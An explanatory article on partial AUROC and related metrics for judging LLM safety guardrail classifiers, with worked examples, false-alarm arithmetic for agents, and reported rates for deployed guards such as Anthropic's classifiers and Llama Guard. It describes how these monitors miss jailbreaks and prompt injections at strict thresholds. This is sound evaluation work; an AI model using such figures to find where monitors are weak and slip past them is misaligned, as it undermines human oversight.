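# Partial AUROC at low false positive rates as a metric for safety classifiers

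## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Partial AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two kinds of example when it may raise only a few false alarms. The name is short for partial area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War, and researchers in medicine, psychology and machine learning later adopted it. Researchers who build safety filters for language models use partial AUROC and several related measures to compare those filters.

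A guardrail classifier, or guard, is a model that scores each prompt, response or agent action for harm, so that software can block the high-scoring ones or send them to a reviewer. Attacks are the examples that a guard should flag, such as a request for help with building a weapon or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's own refusals. Benign examples are all those that the guard should let through.

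### Where the score comes from

Many guards are fine-tuned text classifiers. Developers take a pretrained transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on labelled examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guards, trained several of these and passed the output through a sigmoid, the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Commercial moderation services often return one probability per category of harm instead. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used the highest of these as the service's single score.

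Llama Guard itself, which Meta released, is a language model. Meta fine-tuned it to read a conversation together with a list of forbidden categories, and to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The word alone is a bare verdict, but the probability behind the word is a graded score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) sets out the calculation. Before a language model picks a token it assigns every candidate a raw number, the logit z, and the score compares the logits of the two words that matter:

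p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Equal logits for "safe" and "unsafe" give a score of 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit that is 2 higher gives 0.88. In Microsoft Azure's model card for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the score also comes from the first token. The method doesn't work for guards that output textual tags such as "Safety: Safe" because, according to *OpenGuardrails*, their first token's logits don't give a meaningful score.

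Probes are much cheaper to run. A language model computes long vectors of numbers, its activations, for every token it processes, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks; their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector x of each token by a learned weight vector w, averages over the n tokens of the prompt, adds a constant b and applies the sigmoid:

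score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·x + b )

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compute a probe score at each token while the model is still writing. During training, they average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise one token with an unusually high activation could flag a whole conversation.

Some guards don't return a fine-grained score. Microsoft's Azure content safety service returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, and GPT-4, prompted as a judge, returned only a verdict. Inan and colleagues could therefore compare them with Llama Guard only on measures that need a fixed threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, maps levels such as "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers and treats them as scores, which works but produces many ties.

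### Counting errors at one threshold

The guard flags every example that scores above the threshold. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign example is a false positive (FP), and an unflagged benign example is a true negative (TN).

Suppose a test set holds 200 attacks and 800 benign examples, and at some threshold the guard flags 160 of the attacks and 80 of the benign examples. Then TP = 160, FN = 40, FP = 80 and TN = 720, and the basic measures are calculated from these counts.

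| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 80 / 800 = 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 240 = 0.67 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all examples | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 |
| F1 | 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR) | 0.73 |

TPR, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the guard flags. FPR is the share of benign examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the base rate is the share of attacks in the data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but a low F1 when attacks are rare. F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it doesn't depend on the number of true negatives.

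Each threshold produces one pair of FPR and TPR values, called an operating point. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety checks for AI agents, evaluates Llama Guard 3 8B with its plain safe/unsafe output, which gives a single operating point on each dataset. The guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and mistakenly blocked 9% of harmless actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

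When a guard does provide a score, the method for choosing a threshold varies widely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) applies 0.5 to every guard and dataset, on the grounds that tuning the threshold properly requires knowing the real share of attacks, which is often unknown. *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two thresholds for each guard: the one with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, and the lowest score of any known harmful example, which catches all such examples. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

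Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their main guards so that it triggers refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The guards detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. WildChat presumably contains very little of that, so the 0.1% refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. In their two-stage system, a first guard that takes little compute passes about 10% of all traffic to a stronger one. The first threshold can be this loose because a flag at that stage leads only to a second check.

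### Building the ROC curve

All these choices pick out different points on the same curve. The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. (Some authors use the true negative rate, 1 − FPR, for one of the axes, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) does in its tutorial on evaluation; the picture is the same one in a mirror.)

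In this example, a guard scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and five benign examples at 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. When the threshold is above 0.95, the guard flags nothing, so both rates are 0 and the curve starts at the bottom left corner. In each row below, the threshold drops just far enough to flag one more example.

| Newly flagged example | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
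| attack, 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 |
| attack, 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| benign, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| attack, 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| benign, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| benign, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| attack, 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| benign, 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| benign, 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four attacks moves the curve up by a quarter, and each of the five benign examples moves it right by a fifth. The curve is therefore a staircase that ends in the top right corner, where the guard flags everything. A perfect guard's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores give a curve near the diagonal, because the guard then flags attacks and benign examples at about the same rate.

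The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the developers halved every score, the curve would stay the same, although a threshold left at 0.5 would now flag nothing. The curve therefore describes how well a guard ranks examples, not whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm.

### The area under the curve

AUROC is the whole area under the ROC curve. In the example, this area consists of five columns, each 0.20 wide, with heights of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.80.

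The area under the curve is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen benign example. Four attacks and five benign examples make 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all five benign examples, the attack at 0.70 outscores four, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 0.80, which matches the area. The two calculations agree because each column of the area belongs to one benign example, and its height is the share of attacks that outscore that example. Averaging the heights gives the share of all pairs in which the attack scores higher.

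A tie counts as half a win. If the weakest attack scored 0.40 instead of 0.30, it would tie with a benign example and the total would rise to 16.5 out of 20, or 0.825. The two tied examples would cross the threshold together, so the ROC curve would slope at that point, and the area under it would also be 0.825.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists using one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal. The five-step scale ran from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting ties as half, the abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. That proportion, 0.893, is exactly the area under the plotted curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, and Hanley and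 McNeil attributed the plotted curve's smaller area to the coarse scale.

Their data also show that a coarse scale does the most harm at low false positive rates. Counting only "definitely abnormal" as a flag gives a false positive rate of 2/58, or 3.4%. Adding "probably abnormal" raises it to 13/58, or 22.4%. The reader had no operating point between these two rates, so that part of the ROC curve is just a straight line joining two points. A guard that returns a few severity levels has similar gaps.

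An AUROC of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every benign example, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Values below 0.5 also occur. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports 0.44 for a small Qwen model on one group of AgentDojo tasks, but cautions that this figure is only descriptive because it comes from 21 user tasks and 5 attacks.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure performance at the one in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which examines what happens to a fixed probe when developers update the model under it, therefore tracks the two separately. It counts a guardrail as damaged if false positives at the old threshold at least double or fall by at least half, whatever happens to AUROC.

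Guard papers often report AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. *TWGuard* (2026) writes it as the integral of precision P(R) over recall R from 0 to 1. A common way to estimate it on a finite test set is to go down the ranked list, record the precision at each attack, and average these values. In the nine-example list the values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their average is 0.83. Inan and colleagues used AUPRC as their main measure, and *Safety Reconstructed* pairs it with F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

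### What the base rate changes

TPR uses only the attacks and FPR uses only the benign examples. Adding more benign examples of the same kind therefore leaves both rates where they were, apart from chance variation, and with them the ROC curve and its area. Precision mixes the two groups. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

so precision falls as attacks become rarer, and F1 falls with it. The table takes the guard from the earlier count, with the same 200 attacks, and varies only the number of benign examples.

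| Benign examples | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 19,800 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The guard is the same in every row. At a single threshold, it can have an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced benchmark and 0.14 on traffic that is 1% attacks.

AUROC and AUPRC differ in the same way. If each benign example in the nine-example list is replaced with ten copies, there are 200 pairs of an attack and a benign example. The attack scores higher in 160 of them, so AUROC remains 0.80. But precision drops from 3/4 to 3/13 at the third attack and from 4/7 to 4/34 at the fourth, which lowers AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.59.

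### Partial AUROC

AUROC gives thresholds that flag nine in ten benign examples as much weight as thresholds that flag one in a hundred, even though an operator who needs to keep false alarms rare would never use the looser ones. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* also points out that two classifiers can have the same area and still differ at the threshold of interest. Partial AUROC measures only the area under the left-hand part of the ROC curve, from a false positive rate of zero up to a small limit such as 5%. A classifier does well on it by catching many attacks while flagging few benign examples, and its performance at looser thresholds has no effect. Like the full area, partial AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks examples, not on the base rate. Some researchers instead report the detection rate at one fixed false positive rate, and others plot the whole curve with a logarithmic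 axis that stretches its low end.

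## Why guardrails are judged at low false positive rates

Most requests to a language model are harmless, so if a guard wrongly flags even a small share of them, the false alarms can outnumber the attacks it catches. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that even a modest false positive rate can therefore make a safeguard unusable.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

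Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are benign. A guard with a TPR of 0.8 catches 800 of the attacks, and its FPR determines how many benign requests it flags.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | 800 | about 100 | 88.9% |

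At an FPR of 1%, more than nine in ten flags here are wrong. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, they would need about 360 hours to review them all, compared with 60 hours at an FPR of 0.1%.

Even if the guard caught all 1,000 attacks at an FPR of 1%, precision would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Half of the flags are correct when there are as many false alarms as caught attacks, which in this example happens at an FPR of about 0.08%. As a rule of thumb, most flags are correct only when the FPR is below the base rate multiplied by the TPR.

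The same arithmetic gives low precision even for a detector with very good test results. *PromptShield* (2025) presents a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. The new detector caught 94.8% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, while the best older detector caught 20.4%. If 1 in 1,000 requests were an attack, the new detector's precision at that FPR would be 8.7%.

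The table keeps TPR at 0.8 in every row to isolate the effect of false alarms. In practice, an operator lowers the FPR by raising the threshold, and the guard then misses more attacks. How many more it misses depends on the shape of the ROC curve near its left edge, which partial AUROC measures.

The base rate matters just as much, and operators often don't know it. The dataset behind *TWGuard*, a guard for Taiwanese users, contains 7.18% unsafe prompts, which the paper describes as natural for real chatbot conversations. At that base rate, a guard with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 86%.

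But 7.18% is a doubtful estimate of the unsafe share of real traffic because of how the researchers built the dataset. Of its 1,302 unsafe prompts, a language model generated 633 and 621 came from an online forum. Only 48 came from actual chatbot conversations, out of 21,012 unique prompts, or about 1 in 440. That may be an undercount, since annotators read only the 930 prompts that an automated filter selected. Even so, 1 in 440 is much closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 7%.

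### Several chances for a false alarm

An AI agent may call a tool, read the result and call another tool many times before it finishes a task. If a guard checks each step, each check is another chance for a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the guard flags a harmless step. The step passes with probability 1 − p, and if the steps are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

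1 − (1 − p)^n

With an FPR of 5% per step, a harmless task of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

| FPR per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

*What Can Be Enforced?* reports a 10% false positive rate for Llama Guard 3 8B on AgentDojo. At that rate, the guard would interrupt 65% of harmless tasks with ten independent actions. To interrupt no more than 1% of such tasks, an operator needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% per action.

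Steps in the same task usually aren't independent. An agent may open the same odd-looking file five times, and the guard may flag it every time. Clustered false alarms affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts. If every step in a task got the same result, only a share p of tasks would have a false alarm. The formula is useful as a warning, but measuring the real rate requires counting the tasks that have at least one false alarm.

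Two recent evaluations count false positives per task. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, counts a harmless run as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any point. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which a detector flags at least one tool output.

Repeated checks also give the guard more chances to catch a real attack. *DreamGuard* counts an unsafe run as detected if the guard steps in at least once before the run ends. A task-level TPR can therefore be much higher than the single-step TPR, and should be compared only with a task-level FPR.

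The same problem arises inside a single response when a guard scores each token as the model writes. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, one flag blocks the rest of the response, so they designed the probe's training loss to heavily penalise even a single confident "harmful" prediction in a harmless response. The loss gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's raw score.

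### Rates that developers report for deployed guards

Anthropic has published refusal rates for two generations of its guardrails meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested the first generation on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from free and paid users of Claude.ai. The guardrails increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample.

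Cunningham and colleagues tested the next generation in a shadow deployment, in which the guard scores real traffic but doesn't act on it. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They present this as a large improvement on the previous generation's 0.38%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.38% is a share of conversations, which can each contain several queries.

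Their own comparison of four systems suggests that the new design accounts for little of the drop.

| System | Queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and responses (previous design) | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| One guard that reads the response together with the prompt | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two such guards in sequence, the cheaper one first | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
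| Probe first, then probe and guard combined (final design) | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

Their version of the previous design refused only 0.073% of queries, and two of the intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The final design's clearest advantage is that it needs only about 3.5% of the extra computing power the previous design used. It also has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, which are attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions. But that comparison rests on very small numbers, since testers found 13 such jailbreaks against the first system in the table, then 2, 5 and 1 against the others.

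Nearly all queries from real users are presumably benign, as in WildChat, so a refusal rate of 0.05% means an FPR of at most about 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure the TPR, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system.

False refusals probably don't fall evenly on all users. If they were random and occurred at a rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. But in an earlier test, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A chemist may therefore face many more refusals than the average rate suggests, while someone who asks for recipes may face almost none.

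The strict limit on false positives applies only to the final decision. In the final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times the share that the whole system refuses. This is acceptable because a flag from the probe only triggers another check.

Research papers sometimes report similarly low rates from much less data. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives an FPR of 0.42% for its guard, which is 1 false alarm among 238 benign examples. One more false alarm would have doubled the rate. This result is compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%, or about 100 to 23,000 false alarms in the million-request example.

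### From medical tests to machine learning privacy

Medical researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. McNeil and Hanley (1984) reviewed statistical methods for ROC analysis and discussed in detail the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. They showed how to calculate confidence limits for it and for the reverse, the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate.

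McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, extended the idea from a single false positive rate to a range of them. The full area under the curve is a poor way to compare two diagnostic tests when only some false positive rates matter in practice. McClish proposed calculating the area under just that portion of the curve by numerical integration, and derived estimates of its variance so that researchers could check whether two tests really differed. The worked example used radiologists' ratings of head CT scans.

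McClish's method assumes that the results in each group follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a suitable transformation. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, removed that assumption with an estimator that works directly from the data. Their estimator is more reliable when the assumption is wrong, but moderately less precise when it is right. They used it to compare two blood markers for prostate cancer.

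The part of the ROC curve that matters depends on which error is worse for the user of the test, so it isn't always the part at low false positive rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes how Jiang and colleagues compared radiologists with a computer system at judging whether tumours in mammograms were malignant. They considered a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so they measured only the part of the curve with a TPR of at least 0.9. In that region the computer was significantly better (p = 0.03), although the areas under the full curves did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

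In machine learning, the case for judging classifiers at low false positive rates came largely from research on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker uses the classifier, and a positive is a record that the model was trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, pointed out that earlier papers had reported accuracy, precision and recall for the training records but left out the false positive rate. That rate was high, which made the attacks impractical because most records are not in the training data.

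*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) turned this criticism into a general argument about metrics. It compares two hypothetical methods. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first can expose anyone with confidence.

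Carlini and colleagues showed the problem in a real method, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. Against an image classifier, the method was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of records, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training records. The researchers rejected AUROC as a summary because it averages over every FPR, including rates above 50% that no attacker could use. They also preferred TPR and FPR to precision and recall, since the share of training records in the population is often unknown.

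Researchers studying membership inference recommended plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for a quick comparison, reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" in favour of TPR at low FPR. *Passing the Test You Trained On* adopts the same measure for guards, citing membership inference as a precedent.

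The precedent fits guards only in part. Carlini and colleagues note that someone trying to extract training data loses little by missing a record. An operator, however, may lose a great deal if a guard misses a request for help with a weapon. The argument for judging guards at low false positive rates therefore depends on the volume of harmless traffic and the harm done by each false alarm, not on missed attacks being unimportant. The precedent also doesn't favour partial AUROC, because Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting a curve and a point on it rather than an area.

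### Measures in recent guard evaluations

Many guard evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 report F1 together with error rates at one threshold. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that check the reasoning of language models as well as their answers, reports F1, the false positive rate and the share of unsafe content that a guard misses. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 in its main results and false positive rates only in an appendix.

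*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. It recommends reporting the FPR that a detector reaches on realistic traffic and the TPR for each type of attack at a low FPR, with AUROC only as a supplement. One reason is that a threshold may not produce the intended FPR in practice. With thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

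| Evaluation | Main measures |
|---|---|
| *PromptShield* | AUROC; TPR at fixed FPRs, including 1% |
| *TWGuard* | Precision, recall, F1, FPR, AUPRC |
| Akinrele and Gowda | AUROC, AUPRC, F1 averaged over both classes; TPR at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR |
| *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | F1, precision, recall, FPR, miss rate |
| *TRACE* | F1, FPR, miss rate |
| *DreamGuard* | F1, FPR and detection rate, all for whole tasks |
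| *COGNIT-Guard* | Accuracy, FPR, miss rate |
| *Passing the Test You Trained On* | FPR and TPR at a threshold of 0.5; AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Actual FPR; TPR for each attack type at 1% and 5% FPR; AUROC |
| *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* | Actual FPR divided by its target; TPR at a fixed threshold; AUROC |

These ten evaluations show that researchers have not settled on one measure. They are not a representative sample, so they don't establish how common each measure is across the field. Four of the ten report TPR at a fixed low FPR, usually 1%. A 1% FPR is still 20 times the share of queries that Anthropic's final system refused.

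TPR at a fixed FPR can also overstate how well a detector works. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets the threshold for 1% FPR on the same benign examples it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, and the false positive rate on new traffic may be higher than 1%. Partial AUROC has the same weakness because its false positive rates also come from the test set.

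Guard papers report partial AUROC itself much less often. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which introduces a family of guards, does report it. Its main results use AUROC, AUPRC, F1, precision and recall, and an appendix adds TPR and partial AUROC for FPR limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The paper explains that real-time applications need low false positive rates and that AUROC and AUPRC can misrepresent quality. The larger model, Granite Guardian 3.0 8B, has a full AUROC of 0.871. Its results on a pooled set of public benchmarks were as follows.

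| FPR limit | TPR at the limit | Partial AUROC up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.676 | 0.515 |
| 1% | 0.290 | 0.170 |
| 0.1% | 0.072 | 0.041 |

The guard catches two thirds of the attacks when the false positive rate is limited to 10%, but only 7% when the limit is 0.1%. If 1 in 1,000 requests were an attack, its precision would be 2.8% at a 1% limit and 6.7% at a 0.1% limit, compared with 7.4% and 44.5% in the earlier example, which assumed a TPR of 0.8 at both limits. Public benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, though, so the guard might do better on ordinary traffic.

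The partial areas in the table are probably raw areas divided by the FPR limit, which gives the average TPR over the range. If so, the guard catches 51.5% of attacks on average as the FPR goes from 0 to 10%. The reported value of 0.515 can't be a raw area, because the raw area over that range is at most 0.1.

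## How partial AUROC is computed from scores

Let TPR(u) be the share of attacks that a guard catches when its false positive rate is u. The raw partial area is the integral of this function from a false positive rate of 0 up to the chosen limit α:

A(α) = ∫ TPR(u) du, from u = 0 to u = α

If a guard caught every attack at every threshold, the area under its curve would be a rectangle of height 1 and width α, so A(α) is at most α. Random scores give TPR(u) = u on average, so the area is a triangle of size α²/2. With α = 0.10, a perfect guard gets 0.10 and random scores get 0.005. These numbers are awkward to read, so researchers usually rescale them, most simply by dividing by α, which gives the average TPR over false positive rates from 0 to α.

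### From an area to pairs of examples

Like the full area, the partial area can be read as a probability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative and that the negative's score falls within the range of thresholds the partial area covers. Dodd and Pepe derived this by changing the variable of the integral from the false positive rate to the threshold.

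Let S(c) be the share of attacks that score above a threshold c, and let f(c) be the density of benign scores at c. When the threshold falls by a tiny amount dc, it passes a share f(c) dc of the benign examples, and the false positive rate rises by that amount. As u goes from 0 to α, the threshold falls from the top of the scale to a cut-off c_α, above which exactly a share α of the benign examples lie. The integral becomes

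A(α) = ∫ S(c) · f(c) dc, over all c above c_α

Here f(c) dc is the chance that a random benign example scores about c, and S(c) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than that. Adding up the products gives the chance that two things happen together:

A(α) = P(attack outscores benign example, and benign example scores above c_α)

The second event has probability α by the definition of c_α. Dividing by α therefore turns the joint probability into a conditional one:

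A(α) / α = P(attack outscores benign example, given that the benign example scores above c_α)

So the average TPR up to α equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign example from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign examples. At α = 1, all benign examples are included and the formula gives the full AUROC. The derivation assumes continuous scores, so that no two examples tie. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) starts from the same pairwise form to train classifiers that maximise the partial area.

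### Counting the pairs

The pairwise form leads directly to a method of calculation.

1. Sort the n benign examples from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Keep the first αn of them.
3. For each one, find the share of attacks that score higher.
4. Average these shares to get A(α)/α, and multiply by α to get the raw area.

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, write the calculation as a single formula. With m attacks and k = αn benign examples kept,

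A(α) / α = (1 / (m · k)) · Σ (number of attacks that outscore benign example j), for j = 1 to k

Suppose a guard scores five attacks at 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. It scores twenty benign examples at 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and sixteen different values below 0.30. With α = 0.10, the calculation uses only the two highest-scoring benign examples, 0.85 and 0.60. Two of the five attacks (0.40) score above 0.85, and three (0.60) score above 0.60. The average of these shares is 0.50, and multiplying it by α gives a raw area of 0.05.

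The ROC curve gives the same answer. Each benign example adds a column 0.05 wide under the curve, and the first two columns have heights of 0.40 and 0.60. Their areas are 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to 0.05.

Counting from the side of the attacks shows how differently the full and partial areas treat them.

| Attack | Outscores, of the top 2 benign examples | Outscores, of all 20 benign examples |
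|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 5 of 10 | 93 of 100 |

The full AUROC is 0.93, and 80 of the 93 winning pairs involve the 16 low-scoring benign examples. The attack at 0.30 outscores those 16 examples, which adds a good deal to the full area but nothing to the partial area. An operator who can't flag more than 10% of benign requests would miss that attack.

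The sixteen low scores affect the result only by counting towards n. Without them there would be only four benign examples, and the top two would make up half of the benign data instead of a tenth.

In the partial AUROC, each guard's scores determine which benign examples count, whereas the full AUROC weights them all equally. Narasimhan and Agarwal point out that the partial AUROC is therefore not a sum over a fixed set of pairs, which makes it harder to train a classifier to maximize it directly. Because the selection depends on the guard, two guards tested on the same data may also be compared on entirely different benign prompts.

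*Logistic push* (2016), a training method for medical classifiers, raises the partial area by ranking high-scoring negatives lower. If retraining moved the benign example at 0.85 down to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the two highest benign scores would be 0.60 and 0.50. Three attacks score above 0.60 and four score above 0.50, so the average TPR would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, while the full AUROC would rise only from 0.93 to 0.96.

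All of this requires labels for the benign examples, which real traffic rarely has. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) gives an estimator that needs only known attacks, unlabelled examples and the base rate π. In the setting of a guard, let T be the chance that a random attack outscores a random example of traffic and that this example lies above c_α. Let B be the same chance with a second random attack in place of the traffic example. Traffic consists of attacks and benign requests in the proportions π and 1 − π, so T = π · B + (1 − π) · A(α), and therefore

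A(α) = (T − π · B) / (1 − π)

The subtraction matters even when attacks are rare, because attacks are concentrated at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example, where 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, attacks made up 44.5% of the requests above the threshold at an FPR of 0.1%. The estimator also assumes that the known attacks resemble those in the traffic and that π is correct, and guard operators can rarely be sure of either.

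### When α falls between two false positive rates

With twenty benign examples, the false positive rate can only be a multiple of 0.05. A limit of α = 0.08 corresponds to 1.6 benign examples, and researchers handle the fraction in different ways.

| Treatment of the fraction | Calculation | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Round down to 1 example | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Round up to 2 examples | (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.50 |
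| Take part of the second column | (0.05 · 0.40 + 0.03 · 0.60) / 0.08 | 0.475 |
| Keep whole examples above a cut-off, divide by α | (0.05 · 0.40) / 0.08 | 0.25 |

*Optimizing Two-way Partial AUC with an End-to-end Framework* (2022) rounds down, while Narasimhan and Agarwal round the upper limit up. Their earlier version had two extra terms that made rounding unnecessary, but they dropped these to keep the definition simple.

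The third row is the exact area under the plotted curve, which is what scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, calculates. According to *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the function adds a point to the curve at α, on the straight line between its two neighbours, and discards everything to the right. It then adds up the areas under the remaining segments using the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies each segment's width by its average height.

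The last row shows the easiest mistake to make. Dodd and Pepe interpolate the cut-off score when no benign example falls exactly at the desired false positive rate. But any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.85 leaves only one benign example above it, so the area covers false positive rates up to 0.05, not 0.08. Dividing that area by 0.08 treats the guard as if it caught nothing between 0.05 and 0.08.

These differences shrink as the number of benign examples grows. With 10,000 benign examples, α = 0.08 covers exactly 800 of them, and including one more or one fewer hardly changes the average. But guard evaluations often combine a small benign set with a very low α. With 500 benign examples and α = 0.1%, αn is 0.5. Rounding down leaves nothing to average, while rounding up and interpolation both use only the highest-scoring benign example. Both then give the share of attacks that outscore that example,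 and lowering α further does not change the result.

Scikit-learn rescales the partial area before returning it, so for the 25 scores at α = 0.10 it returns 0.74 rather than 0.05 or 0.50. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, used scikit-learn to compute its partial areas.

A smooth curve fitted to the scores has no steps, so α can fall anywhere on it. The usual choice is the binormal curve,

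TPR(u) = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(u))

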